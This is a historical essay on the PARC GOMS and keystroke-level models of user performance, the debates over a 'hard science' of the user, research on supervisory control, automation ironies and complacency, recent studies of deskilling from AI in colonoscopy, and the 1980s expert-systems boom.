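The psychology group that Newell had proposed began work at PARC in 1974 with two of his doctoral students, Thomas Moran and Stuart Card. Newell visited as a consultant for three or four days a month. *Machinery for managers* (Schirvar, 2023), a history based on Newell's papers, finds that he promised Xerox a "substantial payoff (in dollars)". Newell also hoped the group would bring cognitive psychology into computer science, because his graduate students who were keen on AI were not learning any.

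The group studied text editing, which became such a common subject that the psychologist Thomas Green called text editors "the white rats of HCI" in 1984. The researchers recorded people correcting a manuscript on a computer and asked them to say what they were thinking. Newell and Simon had used the same technique in the 1950s to study how people solve puzzles. The group then transcribed each session into columns for the time, the person's words, where they were looking and which keys they pressed, and divided it into operations lasting from half a second to five seconds.

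In Newell and Simon's theory, a person solving an unfamiliar problem has a goal and a set of operators, which are actions that change the situation. The person does not know which operators lead to the goal, so he or she has to search, as the Logic Theorist did. An experienced typist correcting a manuscript has the same kind of goals and operators but hardly needs to search, because she already knows what to do. The group therefore replaced the search with stored methods and simple rules for choosing among them, and called the result GOMS, after its four parts:

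- **Goals** are what the user wants to achieve, such as correcting a manuscript. The user divides this into smaller goals, one for each marked correction, and divides each of those into finding the line and changing the text.
- **Operators** are the elementary acts of seeing, thinking and moving, such as looking at the manuscript for the next correction (about 1.9 seconds) or pressing a key.
- **Methods** are learned sequences of operators that achieve a goal. One method of finding a line in POET, an editor used at PARC, was to press the linefeed key until the line came up. Another was to type some of the words in the line and let the program search for them.
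- **Selection rules** tell the user which method to use when there are several. For example, an expert may use the linefeed key if the next correction is only a line or two away, and search otherwise.

An analyst using the model starts with the main goal, breaks it down until only operators remain, and adds up their times. The group's first report, in 1976, compared ten versions of the model that differed in detail. In *Studies in the Psychology of Computer Text Editing Systems* (1978), Card also timed people on standard tasks with several editing programs and used the times to predict when a program would outperform a typewriter. He separately proposed a model of the user's goals to describe the editing in more detail.

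The researchers disagreed about what kind of science they were doing. Card admired the time-and-motion studies of Frank and Lillian Gilbreth, engineers who classified factory workers' movements into eighteen basic types, and he proposed a similar catalogue for computer users. Moran objected in May 1975 that the group had to choose between "being psychologists or being time-study hacks". He wanted a theory that could inform design without trying to predict everything a user did. Schirvar shows that Card's general approach prevailed, since building complete models of the user remained a central aim.

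The 1976 report was based on one person, a secretary the researchers called Subject 13. She spent about twenty minutes on a manuscript and typed 103 words a minute. When the group submitted the work to *Cognitive Psychology*, a referee pointed out that few people, even secretaries, type that fast. The group added computer scientists as subjects, and the paper came out in 1980 with "computer text editing" in its title instead of "manuscript editing".

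Schirvar attributes this to a change in the market. Xerox first expected secretaries to use its machines and later hoped to sell them to managers, many of whom thought typing was women's work. By 1983 the group was writing that the user "is not an operator". The referee's objection is enough to explain why the researchers recruited more people, but Schirvar's explanation fits the later wording better and helps explain why a psychology built on the work of secretaries became a general psychology of "the user".

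### The keystroke-level model

GOMS takes a lot of analysis, so Card, Moran and Newell made a simpler version for designers, which *The Psychology of Human-Computer Interaction* (1983) calls the keystroke-level model. The analyst specifies the method, and the model predicts only how long an expert will take to carry it out without errors. The model has six operators.

| Operator | What the user does | Time |
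|---|---|---|
| K | Presses a key or mouse button | 0.2 s for an average skilled typist |
| P | Points at something on the screen with the mouse | 1.1 s |
| H | Moves a hand between keyboard and mouse | 0.4 s |
| M | Prepares mentally for the next step | 1.35 s |
| D | Draws straight lines with the mouse | Depends on their number and length |
| R | Waits for the computer | As long as the user has to wait |

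The figures for K and P are averages. Keying takes from 0.08 seconds for the best typist to 1.2 seconds for someone who doesn't know the keyboard. Pointing follows Fitts's law, a result from experimental psychology, which Card and his colleagues applied to the mouse in the form:

pointing time = 0.8 + 0.1 × log₂(D/S + 0.5) seconds

D is the distance to the target and S is its size. The time rises from 0.8 seconds for a near, large target to about 1.5 seconds for a distant, small one.

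Suppose an expert wants to save a document and has both hands on the keyboard. A shortcut with two keys, such as Control and S, needs one M and two Ks:

1.35 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.75 seconds

To save from a menu, the user moves a hand to the mouse, prepares, points at the menu heading, clicks, points at the command and clicks again:

0.4 + 1.35 + 1.1 + 0.2 + 1.1 + 0.2 = 4.35 seconds

The shortcut is 2.6 seconds faster. If the user then resumes typing, moving the hand back to the keyboard brings the menu's time to 4.75 seconds.

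Placing the Ms takes the most judgement. The analyst first puts one before every command keystroke and every act of pointing at a command, then removes those the user would not need. Users don't stop to think between pointing at a button and clicking it, so the analyst removes the M before the click. The two keys of a familiar shortcut form one unit in the user's mind, so they need only one M. The menu calculation assumes that the heading and the command also form one unit. A user who stops to look for the command after opening the menu needs a second M, which raises the time to 5.7 seconds. Card and colleagues admit that what counts as a unit is sometimes unclear, partly because experts differ.

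A designer can do this arithmetic before anyone has written the program. Kieras (1993), in *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times*, notes that it requires only a design detailed enough to determine what the user must do, not a mock-up. In one of the book's examples, a person typing in BRAVO, PARC's screen editor, notices a misspelled word *n* words back. Erasing back to it, correcting it and retyping the rest takes about 1.6 + 2.16*n* seconds. Selecting the word with the mouse and replacing it takes about 12.1 seconds however far back it is. Erasing is therefore faster only up to about five words back. The researchers then used the model to estimate whether a new command for skipping back over words would be worth adding.

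### How well the predictions matched

To test the model, the group made 1,280 observations of 28 people doing 14 kinds of task on 10 systems. The tasks ranged from changing one word to copying a box in a diagram or logging in to another computer. The participants all used the systems regularly in their work. The researchers told them which method to use, let them practise, and recorded their keystrokes and a video of each session.

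The model's prediction for a single task was typically wrong by about 21 per cent. Chance variation in the measurements explains less than half of that, so most of the error came from the model. Predictions for several tasks together were better because some of the errors cancelled out. For four editing tasks in POET, the model predicted 59.8 seconds and people took 60.1. In BRAVO it predicted 26.9 seconds and they took 27.6. It was less accurate for a third editor, SOS, where it predicted 50.2 seconds and people took 56.0. A designer could have learned from the model that BRAVO was about twice as fast as POET, but it was less reliable for close comparisons. When it correctly picked the faster of two similar drawing programs, Card and colleagues called this lucky because the predicted difference was smaller than the likely error.

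These figures make the model's fit look somewhat better than it would be on new data, because the researchers estimated the 1.35 seconds for mental preparation from the same data they used to check the model. They took the times for pointing and for moving the hand from earlier experiments, and gave each participant a typing test.

They also studied how practice changed the performance of one experienced user, who rearranged the same sentence 1,100 times over eleven sessions. On her seventh trial, the first without an error, the predicted time of 24.1 seconds was within 2 per cent of her actual time, although she paused about thirteen times and the model included seven pauses, each roughly twice as long as hers. By trial 527 her thinking time had fallen to 35 per cent of the prediction. This was extreme practice on one task, and the group concluded that the model suits experts doing varied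 work.

Later researchers tried the approach on other kinds of work. Gray, John and Atwood (1993) used a GOMS model to predict expert performance outside the laboratory and listed versions that others had developed to predict learning and errors as well as time.

Critics also objected to the purpose of the models. In December 1981 three computer scientists wrote to the journal *ACM Computing Surveys*, where Moran had edited an issue on the psychology of computer users. They accused him of trying to control people's behaviour for the sake of the computer's performance, regardless of what people wanted to achieve. Moran answered that "scientific power does not guarantee good taste", and that designers could use a strong psychology of the user for or against users.

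### The dispute over a hard science of the user

In 1985 Newell and Card argued in the new journal *Human-Computer Interaction* that psychologists would keep their place in the field only if they made their science harder, by building theories from which a designer could calculate an approximate answer, as with the keystroke-level model. They warned that "hard science drives out the soft", adapting Gresham's law that bad money drives out good. If psychologists did not change, interface designers would listen instead to computer scientists and AI researchers, whose methods were harder.

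They also complained that millions were spent on compilers, which translate programming languages for the computer, but only pennies on finding out how people use those languages. The web page *Allen Newell*, a collection of quotations, reproduces this passage from their article. Because a programming language has a computer on one side and a programmer on the other, they thought each should get about half the effort.

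John Carroll, a psychologist at IBM's User Interface Institute, rejected the demand for hard, calculating theories in a talk printed in *Psychology and the User Interface* (Carroll, 1986). His motto was that science is always soft at the frontier. He said psychologists could barely construct a calculating theory for well-studied toy problems such as chess, so it was unrealistic to demand one for people writing documents together on workstations with sound and pictures. He argued that demanding hard methods too early would push researchers towards questions that were easy to measure. They would compare the mouse with the joystick in general, although designers needed to know when each was better, or test a language of three commands, although real ones had ten or a hundred times as many.

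He attacked the keystroke model for assuming that users make no errors, when researchers had observed error rates above 30 per cent. The 1983 book supports him. Its figures for how long people took to start each task cover only 885 of the 1,280 observations, and errors probably account for most of the missing 31 per cent. If a theory leaves out a third of what experts do, a designer who relies on it will miss much of what goes wrong, and beginners presumably make even more mistakes.

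Carroll also described how Newell and Card had answered earlier critics. When critics said their science dealt only with tiny actions, they defined psychology as the study of such actions. When critics said it covered too little, they claimed other people's broader work as part of their own programme. Carroll pointed out that these two answers contradict each other. When critics said the calculations took too long to help designers, they replied that interface technology changes more slowly than people think. Carroll's summary is hostile and probably understates the strength of their answers. He and his IBM colleague Robert Campbell made the case at length in *Softening Up Hard Science* (Carroll and Campbell, 1986). They granted that Newell and Card had given the debate a useful reference point, but wanted a research programme that began with the real problems of giving people better computer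 tools.

Carroll recommended methods such as collecting the critical incidents in which users got into trouble, classifying their errors and asking them to think aloud. Thinking aloud was Newell's own method, and the PARC group had built GOMS from it, so the two sides disagreed more about how to use the observations than about what to observe. Newell and Card wanted to turn them into numbers that held for any design, while Carroll wanted quick, fairly rough findings to improve the design at hand. He thought researchers should quantify things only after learning which ones mattered.

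Few designers would guess the crossover at five words in the BRAVO example, and the model gives it in a few lines, so Carroll went too far in describing hard science as a failure in interface design. But the model works for people who know a system well and repeat the same tasks, while many of the people CHI researchers cared about were learning a program that they could stop using. In a later history that Schirvar quotes, Grudin wrote that CHI's psychologists highly respected the PARC models, but that the models described the repetitive expert use that human factors researchers studied.

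Carroll also rejected Newell and Card's view that AI was a hard science. His example was research on advisory expert systems, programs meant to give computer users help and training. He said its researchers had many techniques for conducting a dialogue but did not know when each was useful. They set out to give users advice without studying how people give and take it, and nobody knew how to build such a system quickly or with limited resources.

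## Research on automation and its human operators, 1951 to 2000

The keystroke-level model suited trained people who repeated familiar tasks. Engineers and psychologists had been studying such people since the Second World War in cockpits, control rooms and air defence centres, where machines took over parts of the work long before most people used computers. Thomas Sheridan, an MIT engineer who led much of this research, divides its history up to 1985 into three periods in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (2020). Researchers spent the first fifteen years on displays and controls. Around 1955 they turned to mathematical models of the whole system, with the operator as one component in a loop. Around 1970 they turned to computers that help operators make decisions or carry them out.

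### Fitts's list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts, whose law of pointing Card later applied to the mouse, edited a report on the design of air traffic control. He and nine co-authors wanted a general rule for dividing work between people and machines, and they listed eleven abilities. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces the list in full.

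| People do better | Machines do better |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
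| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Read literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. Researchers later nicknamed it MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". A 1997 review of practice found that designers still used it or a variant more than any other method.

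The obvious weakness of Fitts's list is that machines improve. Fitts and his co-authors admitted that they could not foresee what future machines would do, and machine learning has since given computers a good deal of pattern recognition and inductive reasoning. By 1962 Fitts thought the list "trivial and somewhat misleading". He saw that if psychologists could describe exactly how a person does something, engineers could build a device to do it, so an ability would stay on the human side of the list only as long as nobody understood it. In 1963 Nehemiah Jordan objected to comparing people with machines at all. He argued that the comparison requires describing people as if they were machines, and that an engineer can then always build a better machine. He wanted designers to treat people and machines as complementary.

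Sidney Dekker and David Woods went further in 2002, arguing that a machine cannot replace a person in one task and leave everything else unchanged. Automation alters the work that remains, often in ways nobody planned, so they told designers to ask how people and machines can coordinate instead of who does what. Other researchers replied that engineers could not build anything from this advice.

De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory that predicts which tasks designers will automate, and they show that it does this fairly well with very few assumptions. But a rule that accurately describes what engineers automate can still be poor advice for designers, because the leftover tasks may make a bad job for a person.

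Fitts and his co-authors recommended "great caution" in assuming that people could watch a complex machine and take over when it broke down. They expected pilots who relied too much on the autopilot to lose some skill in flying by hand, and they wanted operators to have active tasks to keep them alert and informed. Later researchers cited their list far more often than these warnings.

### Supervisory control and the ten levels

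In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automatic system, watches it and steps in when needed. Sheridan and his student William Ferrell developed the idea in the 1960s while studying how someone on Earth might work a mechanical arm on the Moon. A radio signal takes more than two and a half seconds to get there and back, so an operator who steers every movement has to wait after each one to see the result. It is quicker to send the arm a short instruction that it can complete by itself.

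Sheridan's laboratory later applied this to underwater work, which was dangerous for divers. In the late 1970s T. L. Brooks, a student there, built SUPERMAN, a system that let an operator teach a mechanical arm to unscrew a nut. The operator placed the arm on the nut, recorded the position, recorded a half turn, and added an instruction to pull gently. If the arm met resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm turned it again. Otherwise the job was finished. The operator saved the whole sequence under one button, started it and watched. The operator could take back control by grasping the control stick or pressing a stop button.

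A supervisor can hand over more or less than this. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 188-page report, set out ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. The levels apply to almost any decision. Suppose two aircraft are on converging courses and an air traffic controller has to turn one of them:

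- At level 1 the controller works out the turn without help.
- At level 2 the computer lists possible turns, and the controller chooses.
- At level 3 it also recommends one, which the controller can ignore.
- At level 5 it selects a turn and sends it to the pilot if the controller approves.
- At level 6 it selects a turn, announces it, and sends it unless the controller stops it in time.
- At level 7 it sends the turn and then informs the controller.
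- At level 10 it decides whether to act at all, and whether to tell the controller.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most to a busy controller, because if the controller does nothing, the aircraft stays on course at level 5 but turns at level 6. The Lisp error corrector DWIM worked roughly at level 6 in its "cautious" mode, since it usually went ahead if the user did not respond within a few seconds, and at level 7 in its "trusting" mode.

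The scale gave engineers a common vocabulary, and versions of it entered official guidance, such as the table of levels in the *Automation* chapter (2003) of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) human factors design standard. But a single scale implies that every increase in automation takes control away from the person. Ben Shneiderman, an HCI researcher, later rejected this assumption by rating automation and human control separately. The scale also mainly covers the choice of an action, and computers do many other things for operators.

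In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens published a revision that divides a task into four stages and rates the automation of each from low to high. For the converging aircraft, the stages are:

1. acquiring information, such as tracking both aircraft by radar;
2. analysing it, such as predicting that they will pass too close;
3. deciding what to do, such as choosing which aircraft turns and how far;
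4. carrying out the decision, such as transmitting the instruction.

One system might automate the first two stages almost completely and leave the decision to the controller. Another might let the controller decide and then send the instruction automatically. The difference between them would be hard to express on the 1978 scale.

The three researchers also proposed that the designer first consider how a given level of automation at each stage will affect the operator's workload, awareness of the situation, vigilance and skill, and then consider the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. Fitts's list compares how well people and machines do a task now, whereas a designer using this method also considers how well people will be able to do it after working with the machine for some time.

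### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had made the fullest case for asking that question. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, with examples from aircraft. She argues that designers who regard the operator as unreliable try to remove that person from the system, but the designers' own mistakes can be a major source of trouble. They also leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate, as Licklider had noticed in the "semi-automatic" systems of the 1950s.

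This arbitrary remainder usually consists of watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge explained why people will do both badly.

Taking over from an automatic system requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly, making the output swing around its target. After months of only monitoring, a former expert may perform like the beginner. If the output starts swinging, he also can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his own action. Takeovers usually happen when something has gone wrong, so they require more skill than usual from an operator whose skill has faded.

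Knowledge of the plant fades in the same way. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching cannot replace this practice. Bainbridge thought the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once operated them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would lack them.

An operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. In manually controlled plants, operators sometimes came to the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has had no such preparation and must act on very little information.

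Bainbridge cited experiments on vigilance, going back to Norman Mackworth's in 1950, which showed that even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. A designer can add an alarm, but somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Companies install computers because they decide faster and weigh more factors than people can, so operators cannot check the decisions as they are made. At best they can judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

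Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest spending on training. She suggested that operators control the plant by hand briefly in each shift or, if managers rejected that idea, practise on a simulator. She thought a plant should shut itself down after a fault if stopping it is cheap and simple. She also thought automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until the fault is beyond control.

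Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" draws on other people's studies, some of which favoured automation. In one cockpit simulator experiment she cited, people controlled a single variable better by hand, but did better with an autopilot when the cockpit was complex. Her ironies show that automation's benefits during normal running are a poor guide to what will happen when it fails, not that automation makes a system worse overall.

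### Experiments on complacency and awareness

Ten years later Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how well people catch a machine's failures. Twenty-four non-pilots used a simple flight simulation in which they kept a marker on target with a joystick, managed the fuel in several tanks, and watched engine gauges for faults. An automatic system also monitored the gauges and corrected most faults, and the participants had to catch the ones it missed. For half the participants, the system's reliability stayed constant, at either 87.5 or about 56 per cent. For the others, it alternated between the two figures every ten minutes.

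People who worked with automation of constant reliability caught about 33 per cent of its failures, while those whose automation varied in reliability caught about 82 per cent. The difference appeared after about twenty minutes. When participants had only the gauges to watch, nearly everyone caught the failures with either version. The people in the first experiment could see the faults, but they had stopped checking the gauges and were attending to the other tasks. Researchers call this automation complacency, though attending to the joystick and the fuel is a sensible choice if the automation seems to be handling the gauges well. Failures were also far more frequent than in a real cockpit, and Bainbridge's argument implies that people would do worse with rarer ones.

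In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had thirty participants work on a simulated control task at various levels of automation, and the automation sometimes failed. Automating the execution of decisions improved performance most during normal operation, but it made people's recovery worse when the automation failed. When the computer chose among the options, people had a lower workload and understood the situation better, but performance improved only slightly. Performance was worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

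This last result suggests that sharing a task with a computer isn't always better than handing it over. It also doesn't fit a simple reading of Bainbridge, in which people understand less as the computer decides more. In this experiment, which part of the task the computer took mattered more than how much it took, and the 2000 revision makes the same distinction.

### Human-centred automation

At NASA's Ames Research Center, Charles Billings, a physician who studied aviation safety, turned these concerns into principles for aircraft designers. He published them as "human-centred automation" in 1991 and expanded them in a book in 1997. Billings reasoned that pilots must remain in command because they are responsible for the safety of the flight. To command effectively they must be involved, which requires knowing what the automation is doing. Automatic systems must therefore be predictable,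 and pilots must be able to monitor them. Billings also wanted the systems to monitor the pilots, and each to have information about the other's intentions.

The 1994 crash of a China Airlines Airbus at Nagoya shows what he was worried about. The first officer accidentally set the aircraft to abandon its landing and climb. The crew tried to continue the approach by pushing the nose down while the autopilot adjusted the tail to raise it, and they did not understand why the aircraft resisted them. The aircraft climbed steeply and stalled, killing 264 people.

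Billings's principles set goals for designers but give little help in reaching them. Goodrich and Boer, two engineers writing a few years later, called human-centred automation "a magnificent ideal" that is difficult to reach in practice. They blamed the nature of human factors findings, which often report what happened in one case without explaining why, so designers have to guess whether a result will hold for their own system. Designers could make some calculations with the keystroke-level model, but nobody had an equivalent for predicting how closely a pilot would still monitor an autopilot after a year.

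### New evidence on skill loss, 2025 and 2026

Bainbridge's prediction about fading skills was hard to test in ordinary work, since few employers take away a working system to see what staff can still do. Four Polish clinics came close to running such a test by accident. At the end of 2021 they installed a program that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Because they were taking part in a trial, they used the program on some days and not on others.

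Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before an AI program was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. The drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years' experience on average.

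Fortune (2025) reported that Marcin Romańczyk, who led the work, was surprised by the result and attributed it partly to over-reliance. He and his colleagues suggest that doctors become less focused and feel less responsible when they get used to a program's help. This is plausible, but it differs from Bainbridge's account of skills fading without practice, because the doctors still did nearly half of their later examinations without the program. If the program caused the drop, it probably affected their attention more than their ability, similar to what happened to the people who stopped checking the gauges.

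The study was observational, so something besides the doctors' exposure to AI may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The clinics did 1,382 examinations in the later period, against 795 in the earlier one. The doctors may have been more hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. The fall was also steepest at two clinics that had started with high rates, and unusually high figures tend to drop back by chance.

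The results for examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of these, compared with 28.4 per cent before they had the program. Budzyń and colleagues infer that earlier trials may have exaggerated the value of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse. But if reliance were the only cause, doctors should have done at least as well with the program as they did before it was introduced. A change in patients or workload would explain lower rates both with and without AI. The difference between 25.3 and 28.4 per cent could be chance, so this is only weak evidence.

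Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London similarly warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline, as quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss after AI exposure in only this study and called it an early signal.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 had a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period when they used a similar program. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The Norwegian team counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres because doctors could record these without waiting for laboratory results.

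| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was gone, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start. The less experienced group's apparent gain, from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, almost disappeared in an analysis that allowed for differences between doctors. The three doctors in that group with the lowest starting rates did only 56 of its 476 examinations in the last phase, which raised the average. Six doctors found fewer polyps at the end, five found more, and two stayed about the same.

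The two trials tested slightly different things. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may wear off once doctors stop using the program. That would fit a lapse of attention better than a lost skill. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have had little to lose, because the program had never improved their results and they may not have relied on it. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a modest decline.

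Neither trial tests Bainbridge's most serious prediction, which concerns people who never learned to do the job by hand. The first evidence on this is mildly encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) retrospectively compared six newly trained doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better in later independent work. Six doctors are far too few to settle the question. Endoscopy also differs from the plants that worried Bainbridge, where the operator might do nothing for weeks, because a doctor using a polyp detector still steers the camera and looks at every image.

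### Why this work stayed apart from CHI

Bainbridge first presented "Ironies of Automation" in September 1982 at a control engineering conference in Baden-Baden, the year before the first conference under the CHI name, and published it in *Automatica*, a control engineering journal. Its last section, on "human-computer collaboration", might have interested CHI researchers, but they were mostly studying users other than the operators of automated systems.

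Pilots, controllers and plant operators use the systems their employers choose. The employers train them for weeks or years and can require regular practice on a simulator. That training costs little compared with losing an aircraft, and the same risk can justify spending years of research on a failure that happens once in a million flights. CHI researchers studied people who might give up on a program within an hour, so they focused on first impressions, ease of learning and everyday errors. Complacency was hardly a problem with a text editor that did nothing until its user pressed a key.

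Operators sometimes avoided automation even when they had no formal choice about using it. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She attributed this to the importance of skill to people's confidence and status. A CHI researcher might have seen this as users rejecting a product, and would probably have wanted to interview them.

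The separation has since narrowed, and a current HCI textbook has a chapter called *Automation*. But many people who use AI at work are still in the position of Bainbridge's operators. In the Polish clinics, for example, the polyp detector switched on or off automatically according to the date, regardless of the doctor's preference.

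## Expert systems and their critics, 1981 to 1993

In the early 1980s, AI researchers were selling expert systems, programs meant to store specialists' knowledge, while Bainbridge was warning that automated plants would leave operators without the knowledge to run them. The systems dealt with one case at a time, such as a patient's infection or a customer's order for a computer. Their builders worked on narrow subjects and no longer tried to write one program that could solve any problem. Grudin notes that people in the field now used the phrase "artificial intelligence" sparingly and preferred names such as "knowledge engineering".

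### How an expert system reasoned

An expert system consists of a list of rules and a separate, general program that applies whichever rules fit the facts, whereas an ordinary program specifies what to do and in what order.

Richard Fikes and other AI researchers at PARC built a small one to advise people on using a large Xerox photocopier. Fikes (1983), in *The Bluebonnet Expert Help System*, the slides of a talk he gave in Rochester, lists its rules. Two of them work together:

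1. If a copy has more than 35 sheets, it is too thick to staple.
2. If the user wants stapled copies and the copies are too thick to staple, explain that the copier cannot staple them and suggest unstapled copies.

Suppose someone asks for stapled, one-sided copies of a 40-page report. Each copy has 40 sheets, so the program applies the first rule and records that the copies are too thick. This fact and the user's request meet the conditions of the second rule, so the program suggests leaving out the staples. If the user asks for two-sided copies, each has only 20 sheets, so the second rule doesn't apply and the copier staples them.

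Neither rule refers to the other. They connect only because the first produces a fact that the second needs, so a builder can add or change one without rewriting the rest. Some commercial systems had thousands of rules. But the program has no other information about staples, and no way to handle a case that its rules don't cover.

### Governments and companies invest

In 1981 Japan, which was already beating American manufacturers in several industries, launched its Fifth Generation project to build computers for logical reasoning. The project used Prolog, a language in which programmers state facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. The United States and Europe responded quickly. American companies set up a research consortium called MCC in 1982, and Congress relaxed antitrust law so that competitors could do research together. Britain's Alvey programme and the European ESPRIT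 programme both began in 1984 and together spent more than $200 million a year on AI, in 2009 dollars, according to Grudin.

The largest American programme was the Strategic Computing Initiative, which ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, started in 1983. Its researchers promised three products:

- a land vehicle that could drive itself;
- a "pilot's associate", a program to assist a pilot in combat;
- a battle management system to help commanders.

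Annual spending on the initiative reached $400 million in 1988. By one estimate, 150 American companies spent $2 billion on AI in 1985. Symbolics and LMI sold expensive workstations designed to run Lisp.

Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford was a leading promoter of expert systems. His colleague Terry Winograd, who had written a celebrated AI program as a student, considered the principles behind Feigenbaum's work "very shallow" and thought Feigenbaum cared mainly about practical use (Vendelø, 2002, *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd*). Winograd also found the Fifth Generation work fairly mundane, though he gave its researchers credit for trying to make something commercially relevant.

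Some of this money went to HCI researchers. MCC hired many of them, including Grudin, to work on Lisp projects. Jim Hollan, who had studied how to make complex systems visible to their users, led a large interface group there. But MCC rejected some HCI proposals because they did not promise a tenfold increase in productivity. Few interface improvements could have met that standard. Even BRAVO, PARC's screen editor, was only about twice as fast as POET. AI researchers promised much more. Douglas Lenat's CYC project, which began at MCC in 1984, was supposed to produce a machine that could educate itself within ten years.

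### Two ways to avoid learning commands

AI researchers and journalists regularly predicted that people would soon talk or type to computers in ordinary language. Companies already sold products of this kind, such as AI Corp's Intellect, which turned a manager's typed English questions about company records into database queries. Grudin writes that few people chose to use Intellect. Government-funded human factors studies did little to increase the use of speech and expert systems.

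The Macintosh, which Apple released in 1984, also spared people from learning a command language by showing them windows, icons and menus. According to Grudin, in 1985 it became the first commercially successful graphical interface. The ideas went back to Sketchpad and NLS, but they did not sell until an affordable machine had enough spare processing power to support them.

The Macintosh also drew more computer scientists to CHI, which had attracted few at first. They included computer graphics researchers who cared more about interaction than about realistic pictures, and some AI researchers, such as Gerhard Fischer, who built programs that criticised and coached their users.

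During the boom, AI received far more money and press coverage than HCI, and by Grudin's account AI forecasts again made other interface research look pointless. But CHI grew in these years, helped by a product developed without help from the AI programmes. AI money also influenced what HCI researchers worked on. In the late 1980s, CHI published more papers on programs that modelled or advised the user, mostly from laboratories such as PARC and MCC, where everybody had an expensive workstation.

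### The end of the boom

By the end of the decade DARPA had spent $2 billion and had none of the three products. The companies selling natural-language programs were failing. Lisp ran almost as well on cheaper computers, including the Macintosh, as on the special workstations. The firms that made the workstations collapsed, and DARPA cut its funding.

Attendance at the main American AI conference, AAAI, was between 4,000 and 5,000 each year from 1986 to 1988. It fell below 3,000 in 1990 and below 2,000 in 1991. Unlike in the 1970s, the field was losing people as well as money.

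HCI did well in the 1990s. Computer science departments hired HCI teachers and made the subject part of their core courses, and the number of HCI graduate students rose as the number in AI fell. But after DARPA's cuts, AI researchers turned to the National Science Foundation, which redirected much of its Human Interaction programme's budget to AI topics. One NSF official told Grudin that his proudest achievement was doubling the funding for language understanding. MCC also closed its large interface group, so some HCI researchers lost their jobs when the AI boom ended. HCI's growth in these years came more from universities and the market for personal computers than from money no longer spent on AI.

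### Suchman and the photocopier

By 1985 Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at PARC, had observed people using a photocopier with an expert system attached. Carroll found that AI research on advisory programs lacked studies of this kind.

The study began with users' complaints to Xerox's field staff that a copier was "too complicated", which baffled its designers. Suchman spent about twenty hours in offices watching new users. She saw that they were confused but was too confused herself to work out why, so she decided she needed video. According to Fikes's slides, the expert system was based on her analysis, made with her colleague Austin Henderson. She doesn't name the system she went on to film, but it was almost certainly his, because it has the same parts and chooses instructions in the same way.

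*Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) is a doctoral thesis published as a Xerox report. Suchman gave people copying jobs that had caused trouble in offices and left them alone with the machine. All were first-time users, because the designers had meant the machine to be self-explanatory. She encouraged them to work in pairs, since two people running a simple machine together tell each other what they think is happening, which lets the researcher know too. Card and his colleagues, by contrast, had tested people who already knew their systems.

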